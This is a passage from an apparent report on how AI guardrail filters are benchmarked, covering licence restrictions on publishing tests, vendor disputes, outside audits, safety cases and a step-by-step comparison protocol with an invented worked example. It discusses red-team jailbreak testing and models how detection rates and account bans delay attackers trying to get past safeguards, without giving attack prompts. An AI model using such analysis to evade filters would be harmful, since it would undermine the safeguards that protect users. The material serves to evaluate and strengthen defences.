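Read literally, though, "all information necessary to replicate" includes the prompts, which vendors such as NeuralTrust and Lakera have good reason to keep private. A tester may therefore have to choose between spoiling the test for later use and breaching the contract. Giving the prompts only to AWS wouldn't solve this, because the terms also require the information in the publication, and AWS, as one of the tested companies, could use the prompts to prepare for later tests.

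The second condition, reciprocity, mostly affects competitors. A university has no guardrail for AWS to test, so it gives up nothing. If a vendor's own licence forbids benchmarks, benchmarking AWS removes that protection, at least against AWS, even if the vendor never publishes the results. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce this. *Benchmark Reciprocity Clause*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says that enforcement depends on the applicable contract law and on whether AWS is bound by the other vendor's terms.

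AWS also makes an exception for products that aren't yet generally available. Under the same terms, a customer's observations about a beta service belong to AWS and are confidential. A beta product is likely to change, so a published score would soon be out of date, but AWS can still advertise the product while it is in beta.

Cloudflare uses both approaches. Its general terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Benchmarking Disclosure Obligations* (2026), set nearly the same two conditions as AWS's. Its enterprise agreement, which carries the same date, allows benchmarks only for the customer's internal use. As a result, large customers, who probably have the best data on how Cloudflare's filters perform in practice, have less freedom to publish than small ones.

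The difference between a ban and a conditional permission affects what the public learns. Suppose three outsiders test a guardrail and rank it first, third and fifth. If the contract requires the vendor's approval, the vendor can approve the first result and withhold approval from the others. Readers then see one independent test, which the product won, and can't know about the other two. Under AWS's conditions, all three testers can publish, and AWS's remedy for a bad test is to show what was wrong with it.

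### Vendors' reasons, and what courts have done

Vendors have good reasons to worry about outside tests. A tester may leave a filter switched off, use an old version or run the product at an unsuitable threshold, and the bad score will stay online long after people forget the mistake. The tester may also be a competitor. A detailed report of successful attacks can help attackers before the vendor has fixed the weaknesses.

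If testers fully disclose their method, the vendor can identify any error or conflict of interest, which answers most of these worries. A short delay before publication would deal with the attacks. None of these reasons requires a permanent ban on publishing a detection rate.

There is little evidence about whether courts will enforce bans on publishing test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive but did not decide whether a more carefully drafted ban would be valid.

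Miller and Heymann report that years after the 2009 comparison, lawyers for one of the two tool companies demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university's lawyers refused and prevailed without a court ruling. An independent researcher without a legal department might have given in, so a contract clause can suppress results even if no court would enforce it. Such cases leave little trace, and nobody knows how many guardrail tests have gone unpublished for this reason.

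### Fights over security tests

Antivirus and related products have a longer history of outside testing than AI guardrails, and the best-known dispute shows that a vendor can have valid objections to a test. In February 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued the testing company NSS Labs in a federal court in Delaware to stop it from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon product. CrowdStrike said that NSS had obtained the software through a reseller in breach of CrowdStrike's terms, and that the test was incomplete and used the wrong settings. NSS said that buyers needed independent results and that CrowdStrike was trying to suppress them. The judge declined to block publication, and NSS released the results within days.

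The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS retracted its assessment. It acknowledged that the test had been incomplete and that it hadn't properly configured Falcon with its prevention features switched on. A settlement isn't a finding of fact, and a small testing company facing a much larger one may agree to a statement it wouldn't otherwise make. Still, the same kind of error could explain some of the low scores for Amazon's guardrail. Buyers could have relied on the NSS result for two years before it was withdrawn. If NSS had published the full configuration at the start, outsiders might have found the problem within a week.

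In 2018 NSS also brought an antitrust suit against the security companies CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, and against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include both vendors and testers. NSS alleged that the vendors had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow AMTSO's testing standard, and that they used licence terms to prevent tests they didn't like. AMTSO denied this and said that its standard was voluntary and meant to make tests fair and transparent. NSS later dropped the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. NSS closed in 2020, citing the effects of the pandemic.

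Vendors gain influence over the people who test their products when they help write the testing standard and the testers depend on their cooperation. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid, because vendors know best how to configure their products, and a standard written without them will contain mistakes.

Vendors can also stop taking part in public evaluations. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs evaluations in which it imitates known attackers and records what each security product detects. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks took part in 2024 but withdrew from the 2025 round. All three said they wanted to put their resources into product development and customers. MITRE said it would revive a forum for consulting vendors.

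The companies' explanation is plausible, since preparing for an evaluation takes engineers' time. But a company that expected a poor result would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one. MITRE doesn't rank the products, but vendors have long used its data to advertise themselves as winners. When some of the largest vendors are missing, such a claim covers fewer competitors, and a reader who sees only the advertisement may not notice.

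Guardrail testers depend less on vendors' cooperation than MITRE does, because they can pay for most services by the prompt or download the model. Contract terms therefore matter more, since a vendor that can't avoid a test by declining to take part can still try to forbid it.

### Protecting outside testers

Miller and Heymann wanted regulators or legislators to act, arguing that buyers would otherwise depend on vendors' marketing departments. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) makes a more developed proposal for AI models. It recommends safe harbours, which are commitments not to punish people who test a system in good faith.

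Researchers reviewed the policies of seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none fully protected outside testers. Companies' terms often prohibited the research, and some companies suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. Yet in July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for such research.

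The proposal's promise not to suspend registered researchers would let guardrail testers finish their tests. Without it, an account that sends 10,000 jailbreaks in an afternoon looks like an attacker's, and an automated system may close it halfway through the test.

The safe harbour proposal fits guardrail comparisons less well in other respects. The review covered model developers, not guardrail vendors. The proposal also grew out of research on flaws, where a tester finds a weakness and reports it so that the company can fix it. A comparison may reveal no new flaw and show only that one product catches 80% of attacks and another 90%. A vendor could honour a safe harbour for people who report vulnerabilities and still forbid them to publish such a result.

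The security-research protections that Stanford HAI cites as a model have a similar gap. They include safeguards from the US Department of Justice, which can decline to prosecute a researcher but can't stop a company from suing for breach of contract. To protect comparisons, a vendor would have to waive its benchmarking clause or a legislature would have to void such clauses.

"Good faith" is also harder to define for comparisons. A safe harbour that covered competitors would protect a vendor that deliberately runs its rival's product at a bad setting, but excluding them would rule out most existing guardrail tests, including some informative ones. AWS's terms avoid this problem because they depend on what the tester disclosed rather than why the tester ran the test. A safe harbour could do the same, perhaps with an exception that lets testers show their prompts to a neutral party instead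 of publishing them.

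## Consequences for safety claims and outside audits

People use guardrail scores to claim that one product beats another, that a product meets a stated level (such as catching 95% of attacks), or that the chatbot or agent it protects is safe enough to run. Evidence for one of these claims isn't enough to support the next.

### From a ranking to a safe system

A ranking can hold up even when the scores behind it change a lot. When Li and colleagues overruled the labels on 166 of their test prompts, all four products kept their places, but DKnownAI Guard's detection rate rose from 82.3% to 96.5%. A buyer who only wanted the best of the four would have chosen the same product either way, but DKnownAI Guard would have met a contract's 95% detection requirement only with the revised labels.

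The top three content-moderation systems in the test by Waibl and colleagues can't be ranked with confidence, but each caught at least 92.9% of the harmful prompts.

To show that a product meets a stated level of performance, a vendor has to test the version and threshold the buyer will run on a large enough sample of prompts that resemble the buyer's traffic and are labeled according to the buyer's policy. DKnownAI Guard caught 822 of 852 harmful prompts, or 96.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95.0% to 97.5%. This result only just supports a claim of 95%, and only for prompts like those tested.

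Showing that a whole system is safe takes a different kind of argument, which engineers call a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Input and output filters are one of its six safeguards. The others are refusal training, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily patches.

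The developer in the example tests these safeguards as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to harm.
2. A red team, whose members earn money for succeeding, tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil the requests. The developer records how many each member gets through over time.
3. The developer doesn't ban the red team's accounts, but adds time to a member's record for each ban that would have occurred. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
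4. The developer converts these times into an estimate of expected harm per year.
5. Testing continues after release. If the forecast risk approaches a set threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

Step 4 uses Clymer and colleagues' uplift model. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual harm is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

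The formula treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose someone needs r answers and could use Q answers per day from an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, this person reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q days.

A guardrail's detection rate matters to the extent that it slows an attacker down, and that delay depends on the rest of the system. Suppose one filter blocks 90% of attempts and another blocks 95%, each attempt takes three minutes, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success. An attacker needs on average ten attempts per answer against the first filter and 20 against the second, so getting 50 answers takes 25 hours with the first and 50 with the second. A project that would have taken eight 40-hour weeks now takes 8.6 weeks with the first filter or 9.3 with the second, and neither delay would deter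 many people.

Suppose the developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, and a new account takes a working day to get. The first filter leads to 45 bans, which add nine weeks, and the second leads to 95, which add 19 weeks. The better filter's advantage is much larger with bans than without them. But if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works every time, getting the 50 answers takes two and a half hours with either filter, and nobody gets banned.

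A vendor's score leaves gaps at several points in the argument:

| What the developer must show | Evidence in the example | What a vendor's score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent real misuse | Expert judgement | Whether the prompts cover the route to harm that matters |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Nearly identical safeguards, with one difference that experts judge harmless | Which version and threshold the customer will run |
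| The red team is more capable than the expected attackers | Members hired for skill, paid for success and without equity in the company | How the filter does against people who adapt, since most tests use a fixed list of prompts |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments | Whether an update weakens the filter, or the operator loosens it to reduce false alarms |

The developer in the example also promises not to train the safeguards on the red team's prompts, except through the normal patching process. This guards against the kind of overfitting that makes scores on public test sets unreliable.

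The example has weak points. Much of the evidence is "expert assessment", and Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The example covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend, not skilled groups, and assumes that causing harm takes weeks and many requests. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards failed completely, so a one-month response was fast enough, but it would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days.

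Waibl and colleagues call guardrails the base of "every safety claim a deployer can make". That is closer to the truth for a small company that rents a model it can't retrain. But even that company can usually ban accounts and limit what its chatbot can access, and a guardrail score doesn't measure either.

### Advertising law and the Workado case

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Workado of overstating the accuracy of its tool for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The tool isn't a guardrail, but it is also a text classifier with an advertised accuracy, and the claim failed in the same way that guardrail claims often do.

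According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testing showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic text written by AI, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would detect. If that test contained only AI-written text, the 53% is a detection rate and doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing as AI-written.

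The FTC attributed the gap to training data. It alleged that Workado told customers it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. The 98% figure might have been right for student essays. Attack detectors have the same problem with kinds of text that were missing from their training data.

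Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported that the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its AI-detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order, which was to last 20 years, also required Workado to describe on its website the evidence behind each claim, and required that evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Under a similar rule, a guardrail vendor might have trouble relying on a test of a version it no longer sells.

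The FTC's order binds only Workado. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, but expects them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Workado advertised how well its own product performed, but claims to outperform a rival face additional rules. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor over false or misleading advertising. If the advertisement cites tests as proof of superiority, the company suing can win by showing that the tests weren't reliable enough to support that conclusion. An undisclosed difference in settings could make a test unreliable in this way. A vague boast such as "industry-leading" is usually safe, because courts treat it as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. A vendor therefore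 takes more legal risk by publishing a precise comparison than by publishing a slogan.

The EU's directive on misleading and comparative advertising requires comparisons to be objective and to cover material, relevant, verifiable and representative features. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell readers where and how they can check those details themselves or have an expert check them. By analogy, a vendor with a secret set of attack prompts might have to let an outside expert examine it. The competitor with the strongest motive to challenge a claim may still struggle to gather evidence if a benchmarking clause forbids it to publish tests of the product.

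Organisations that run tests can add their own rules. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety test for AI models with over 24,000 prompts per language. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to advertise only official results, require them to name the system, language and test version, and permit comparisons only between results from the same version and language. This stops a company from advertising the best of many practice runs. But the guidelines also forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, and this ban seems to cover a critic who reruns part of the test to check an official score.

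### What an auditor can find out

How much an outside auditor can check depends mostly on access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's report only | Whether the figures add up, support the headline and exceed chance | The labels, the rival's settings, contamination, unpublished runs |
| The product's interface | Detection and false-positive rates on new prompts, at the thresholds the product offers | Results for past versions, contamination, unpublished runs |
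| Training data and logs | Overlap between training and test prompts, the number of recorded test runs, the share of attacks in real traffic | Disputed definitions of harm, attacks that nobody noticed, new kinds of attack |

An auditor can find some problems from the report alone. NeuralTrust's own table shows that its false-positive rates weren't quite matched, and DKnownAI's counts show that one of its first places depended on a single prompt. But an auditor who sees only the report has to trust the counts. Stanford HAI makes the same complaint about AI model developers, who advertise safety based on internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce.

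An auditor with access to the product can write new prompts and see whether the scores hold. An ordinary customer account is best, because the vendor can't give it special settings. But a drop in scores alone can't prove contamination, and the auditor may misconfigure the product, as NSS Labs did with CrowdStrike's.

Auditors can settle some of these questions with access to training data and logs. Liu, for example, searched PIGuard's training data and found that it overlapped with a public benchmark. If the vendor kept complete records, an auditor could also count the versions and thresholds the vendor tried before publishing.

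Logs are much less useful for finding missed attacks, because an attack that gets past the filter looks like ordinary traffic. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts. About one in 20,000 of the prompts it passes is a missed attack. An auditor who read a random sample of 10,000 of those prompts would have a 60% chance of finding none.

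An auditor with full access to one vendor still can't verify a comparison between that vendor's product and a rival's. The auditor would also need the rival's training data to know whether the test favoured either product, and the rival has little reason to share it.

### Who pays and who chooses the tests

A competent, honest auditor can still produce a misleading report if the vendor sets the scope. If a vendor hires a firm to check the vendor's scores on the vendor's own prompts, the firm may correctly confirm every figure. The vendor can then advertise an audited lead that still depends on test data it made itself.

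In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose any commercial ties and what they left out, and says a firm that helped design the controls deserves scrutiny if it also assesses them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the points are sound.

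More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods and the access they had. They also want AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The payment condition removes the most obvious incentive to favour the client, but an auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to please a client who decides whom to hire next year.

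Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to give this kind of access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

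These arrangements concern the developers of the most advanced models. A company that only sells guardrails could adopt the same conditions much more easily, since an auditor needs days rather than months to run a filter on new prompts.

### The EU code and the US accord

Neither of the two main sets of commitments on AI safety requires guardrail figures that buyers could compare.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, for developers of the most capable models, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Waibl and colleagues matched their harm categories to the first three so that developers could use the results as evidence. They left out loss of control because it doesn't apply to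 tests of filters.

The chapter lists filtering of inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard and calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions. But it sets no minimum detection rate or common set of test prompts, so two developers could both follow it without publishing results that a buyer could compare. Because the chapter addresses model developers, a company that only sells guardrails has no duties under it.

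The US accord is newer and much shorter. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page document with President Trump on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
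- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX, rather than xAI, as the sixth company. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

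In Mascellino's report, none of the four layers includes a shared test or a published score. If each company writes its own minimum standards, a filter that passes one company's audit may fail another's. The six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, whose filters appear in all five vendor rankings described earlier.

That isn't necessarily a flaw in the accord, because an auditor checking whether one company's controls work is examining the third kind of claim and doesn't need to know whether a rival's filter is two points better. The accord wasn't written for the thousands of companies that buy guardrails, which need comparable figures more.

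### The case for imperfect figures

Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model of risk is generally more helpful than no model, and the same is largely true of vendors' scores. A buyer without figures would have to choose by price, brand or sales pitch. A flawed test can still expose a large weakness, such as a filter that catches almost nothing in Chinese, even if a setting turns out to be the cause.

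Vendors' tests may also be more trustworthy about other companies' products than about their own. DKnownAI benefits from ranking itself first but has less interest in whether Amazon or Microsoft comes third. A buyer can ignore each publisher's own product and compare the rest across several tests. This doesn't always settle the order, since GuardionAI and DKnownAI rank Amazon and Microsoft in opposite orders, but it shows the buyer which pairs are still in doubt.

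The weak points in DKnownAI's and Gate's comparisons are visible only because both vendors published so much detail. If buyers punish vendors for flaws in detailed reports but not vendors who publish only slogans, vendors will publish more slogans and fewer detailed reports.

A figure does more harm than good when it replaces a check that the buyer would otherwise have made. Workado's customers could have tried the detector on ten texts they had generated with ChatGPT, but those who believed the advertisement had little reason to. A tool that catches 98% of such texts gets all ten right 82% of the time, while one that catches 53% does so about once in 570 attempts.

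## A protocol for comparing guardrails

Testers can avoid most of these problems by making the important decisions before they see any results. A fair comparison has ten steps:

1. Write down the use case, the policy that defines harm, one main measure and the smallest lead that would matter to a buyer. Publish this plan.
2. Collect harmless prompts from real traffic and harmful ones from several sources, none of them a guardrail vendor.
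3. Have at least three people label every prompt without seeing each other's answers.
4. Split the prompts into a tuning set and a secret test set.
5. Add two baselines: a generalist model with a plain prompt, and a trivial filter such as a list of banned words.
6. Note each product's default settings, then give every product the same number of trials on the tuning set to find better ones.
7. For the tuned comparison, choose thresholds that give every product about the same false-positive rate on harmless traffic.
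8. Show each vendor how its product is configured and how it did on the tuning set, and fix any mistakes.
9. Run the default and tuned versions on the secret test set within a few days. Record the dates, versions and raw replies.
10. Compare the products with a paired test. Report detection, false alarms, delay and cost separately, and keep default and tuned results apart.

### Labels and data

A policy is specific enough if strangers would apply it the same way. "Dangerous medical content" fails that test, while "requests for prescription drugs without a prescription" comes much closer to passing.

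Testers can check this by measuring how often annotators agree, after allowing for chance. Suppose two annotators each label a third of the prompts harmful and agree on 95% of them. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 56%. Cohen's kappa divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.95 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.89. A low kappa usually means the policy needs rewriting.

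Few guardrail tests report such a figure. Waibl and colleagues list the lack of independent annotators as a limitation. For their test of response filters, one author checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful responses.

If the annotators still disagree about a prompt after discussing it, the tester should score it separately instead of dropping it. Products often differ most on these prompts, and a buyer may have a firm view about them.

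Harmless prompts should come mainly from ordinary traffic, because that is where customers will encounter false alarms. A second, smaller set should contain harmless prompts that look like attacks. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a commercial laboratory's plan for testing AI security products, includes good examples, such as malicious text that a user quotes for analysis and a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. The two sets need separate false-positive rates, because combined they would not represent any customer's traffic.

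When splitting the prompts, the tester should put all versions of an attack on the same side, and preferably all prompts from the same source. Otherwise products can score higher because the test material is familiar, as detectors did in the leave-one-dataset-out tests.

### How many prompts

A guardrail with a 1% false-positive rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n harmless prompts without a false alarm. That chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

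But 300 is a bare minimum, because good products will often fail such a test by bad luck. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the same conclusion:

| Harmless prompts | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | More than 99% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | More than 99% |

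A buyer who expects very few attacks may need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low requires testing about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

The number of harmful prompts depends on the smallest lead worth detecting. Suppose one product catches 95% and another 96.5%, and each gets its own random sample. The number of prompts per product is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

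where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance cutoff at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real. With these rates, n is 7.84 × 0.0813 / 0.000225, or about 2,800.

Giving both products the same prompts and using a paired test reduces the number. If the products disagree on a share d of the prompts and the gap is g, the formula becomes n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g². The saving depends on how many misses they share:

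| Design | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Separate samples | 2,800 for each product |
| Same prompts, weaker product shares half of the better one's misses | 1,740 |
| Same prompts, it shares 70% | 1,250 |
| Same prompts, it shares 80% | 1,010 |

The BELLS-O results suggest that sharing of 70% to 80% is realistic for leading products. Even so, all these prompt counts exceed the 852 harmful prompts in the test that DKnownAI Guard won. They also assume that the prompts are unrelated, so a tester who disguises each of 100 requests in ten ways needs many more than 1,000 prompts.

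### Baselines and equal tuning

Including a trivial filter in the comparison shows how hard the test is. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, gives an example in a September 2026 guide to its evaluation tool EvalHub. A filter made of text patterns was 51.1% accurate on a set of prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, while a small trained classifier was 88.9% accurate.

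The pattern filter, which Red Hat calls only marginally better than a coin flip, was less accurate than blocking every prompt. The published rates imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that always blocked would have been right about 57% of the time. The pattern filter caught 16.5% of the attacks and flagged 3.3% of the harmless prompts, while the classifier caught 82.3% and flagged 2.3%.

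Equal tuning requires a rule about who tunes the products. If the tester tunes them all, the product the tester knows best has an advantage. If vendors tune their own, they can use their engineers' knowledge, but a vendor may supply a configuration that no customer could get. A reasonable compromise is to give all vendors the same tuning prompts and number of trials, and to accept only settings that an ordinary customer can choose. According to AV-TEST's *Test modules under Windows*, the antivirus laboratory similarly lets manufacturers specify the configuration of corporate products, but it installs home products with default settings.

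Matching false-positive rates is harder when a product returns only a few levels instead of a score. The tester can then pick one of that product's levels and adjust the other products to match its false-positive rate. The match will always be approximate. If a product flags 20 of 2,000 harmless tuning prompts, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, so the report must also give each product's false-positive rate on the test set.

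### An invented comparison

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to screen the questions customers type into its chatbot. The vendor of a guardrail called Alder advertises a seven-point lead in detection over a cheaper product called Birch. The pharmacy hires a tester.

The policy is to flag requests for help obtaining prescription drugs without a prescription, making illegal drugs or poisoning someone. Questions about doses and side effects count as harmless. The main measure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The pharmacy decides that a lead under 1.5 percentage points wouldn't affect its choice.

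The tester takes 5,200 candidate harmless questions from the pharmacy's logs and removes personal details. A pharmacist and two freelance security testers write 2,100 candidate harmful ones. Three annotators label all 7,300 and agree unanimously on 7,000, which the tester divides as follows:

| | Tuning set | Secret test set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The 300 disputed prompts form a separate set.

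The tester gives each system 20 tuning trials. Birch improves most when the tester switches on its drugs category, which is off by default. Birch returns only four levels. With the cutoff at one level, it flags 16 of the 2,000 harmless tuning prompts, and at the next it flags 90. The tester chooses the cutoff that flags 16, then raises Alder's threshold until Alder also flags 16.

Before the secret test, both vendors inspect their configurations and logs. Birch's engineers notice that the tester's software cuts off every prompt after 500 characters. The tester fixes this for all the systems and repeats the tuning. The secret test then gives these results:

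| System | Default detection | Default false positives | Tuned detection | Tuned false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 96.0% | 4.4% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Birch | 89.0% | 0.6% | 92.0% | 0.8% |
| Generalist model | 90.8% | 1.7% | 92.4% | 0.9% |
| Banned-word list | 22.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 0.9% |

At default settings, Alder has the lead it advertises, but it also flags seven times as many harmless questions. At similar false-positive rates, its lead is 1.4 points.

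In the tuned comparison, Alder missed 99 harmful prompts and Birch missed 120, including 70 that both missed. Alder alone caught 50, and Birch alone caught 29. McNemar's statistic is (50 − 29)² / (50 + 29), or 5.6, which is above the cutoff of 3.84, so Alder's lead is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the lead is 0.2 to 2.6 points. The result needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the plan named this pair and this measure in advance.

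The test did not show that either product's false-positive rate is below 1%. That required flagging no more than 20 of the 3,000 harmless prompts, but Alder flagged 27 and Birch 24. The difference of three could easily be due to chance.

The pharmacy gets a million prompts a month, about 1,000 of them harmful. Alder would catch 934 of those and Birch 920. Alder costs 30 cents per 1,000 prompts and Birch 10 cents, so the pharmacy would pay $200 more a month to catch 14 more harmful requests. Alder is also slower, taking at least 400 milliseconds on its slowest 5% of prompts, while Birch takes at least 90. The pharmacy could reasonably buy Birch, since Alder's measured lead is below the 1.5 points the pharmacy had said would matter. It could also buy neither, because the generalist model it already uses scored between the two.

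Alder's vendor can still advertise the result in a form that others can check: "From 9 to 13 November 2026, Alder 4.1 caught 93.4% of 1,500 harmful requests to a pharmacy chatbot and Birch 2.0 caught 92.0%, with false-positive rates of 0.9% and 0.8% on 3,000 customer questions." The supporting report would give the labels, settings and interval.

Suppose a second tester repeats this comparison with 1,500 new harmful prompts of the same kind. Even if Alder's true lead is exactly 1.4 points, the new result has only about a 66% chance of being significant, so about one in three competent replications would "fail" without anyone having made a mistake. The second tester should therefore report the size of the new lead and whether it is compatible with the old one, as well as whether it passes the 5% cutoff.

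### Rules for comparing scores

Several organisations already enforce parts of this procedure. Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, publishes any-guardrail, a software library that lets developers run many guardrails through one interface. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the library ranks scores against each other only if they share the same data version, label assignment, measure, threshold rule and test software. For example, it does not rank F1 at the best possible threshold against F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, or results on one release of ToxicChat against results on another.

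The library also records whether a score came from a publication or a new measurement, and whether the guardrail was trained on the test data. Missing scores appear as a dash, so a reader can't mistake them for zeros.

Letting scores share a column only when their test conditions match prevents a common error with little effort, but it doesn't fix a bad test. For example, if two vendors both choose their thresholds after seeing the answers, their scores can still share a column because they follow the same threshold rule. The matching conditions also leave out the test date, which matters for hosted products.

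EvalHub fixes the test in advance. Each of its presets specifies the data sets, the measures, and which labels mean that the guardrail should block a prompt, so two developers who use the same preset score their products in the same way. However, the guardrail presets use public data sets, which any vendor can train on.

MLCommons also has detailed rules for advertising AILuminate results. A company must give the date it retrieved a result and may not compare it with one from a different benchmark. It may combine several official results into one score if it cites each of them and explains the method. These rules don't cover guardrails, but a guardrail benchmark could adopt them almost unchanged, preferably without the ban on publishing unofficial results.

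### Rules for testers and vendors

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers how testers and vendors treat each other. A tester must announce a public test at least five business days ahead and describe its method and scoring. A vendor that agrees to certain disclosures can then audit how the tester configured its product and publish comments on the result. The vendor must reveal any known difference between the tested version and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a version made to do especially well in tests a "golden sample".

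The standard also covers the kind of mistake that NSS Labs made with CrowdStrike's product. If a product's detection rate suddenly drops from 90% to zero, the tester must try to contact the vendor instead of simply reporting a failure. A vendor can ask to be left out of a test, but the tester doesn't have to agree unless the test plan offers that choice.

AMTSO states that following its standard doesn't guarantee accurate results. A tester could give notice, disclose its funding, allow audits and still use 50 unrepresentative prompts. The standard also lets testers charge vendors for previews and disputes. If access to the dispute process was restricted and only some vendors took part, the tester has to say so next to the scores.

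SecureIQLab has applied a newer version of this standard to AI security products. Its plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight that test for false alarms, and the laboratory runs each test case several times. Vendors can review preliminary results and dispute them with evidence, and the laboratory retests if it confirms a configuration error.

Two of the laboratory's choices limit what a buyer can learn. It tests products at their vendors' recommended defaults, so a buyer can't tell a weak detector from a cautious default. It also combines blocking and logging into one score. A product gets 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, 25% for logging it without blocking it, and zero otherwise. A product that blocks every attack but logs none therefore gets the same 75% as one that logs every attack but lets a third of them through.

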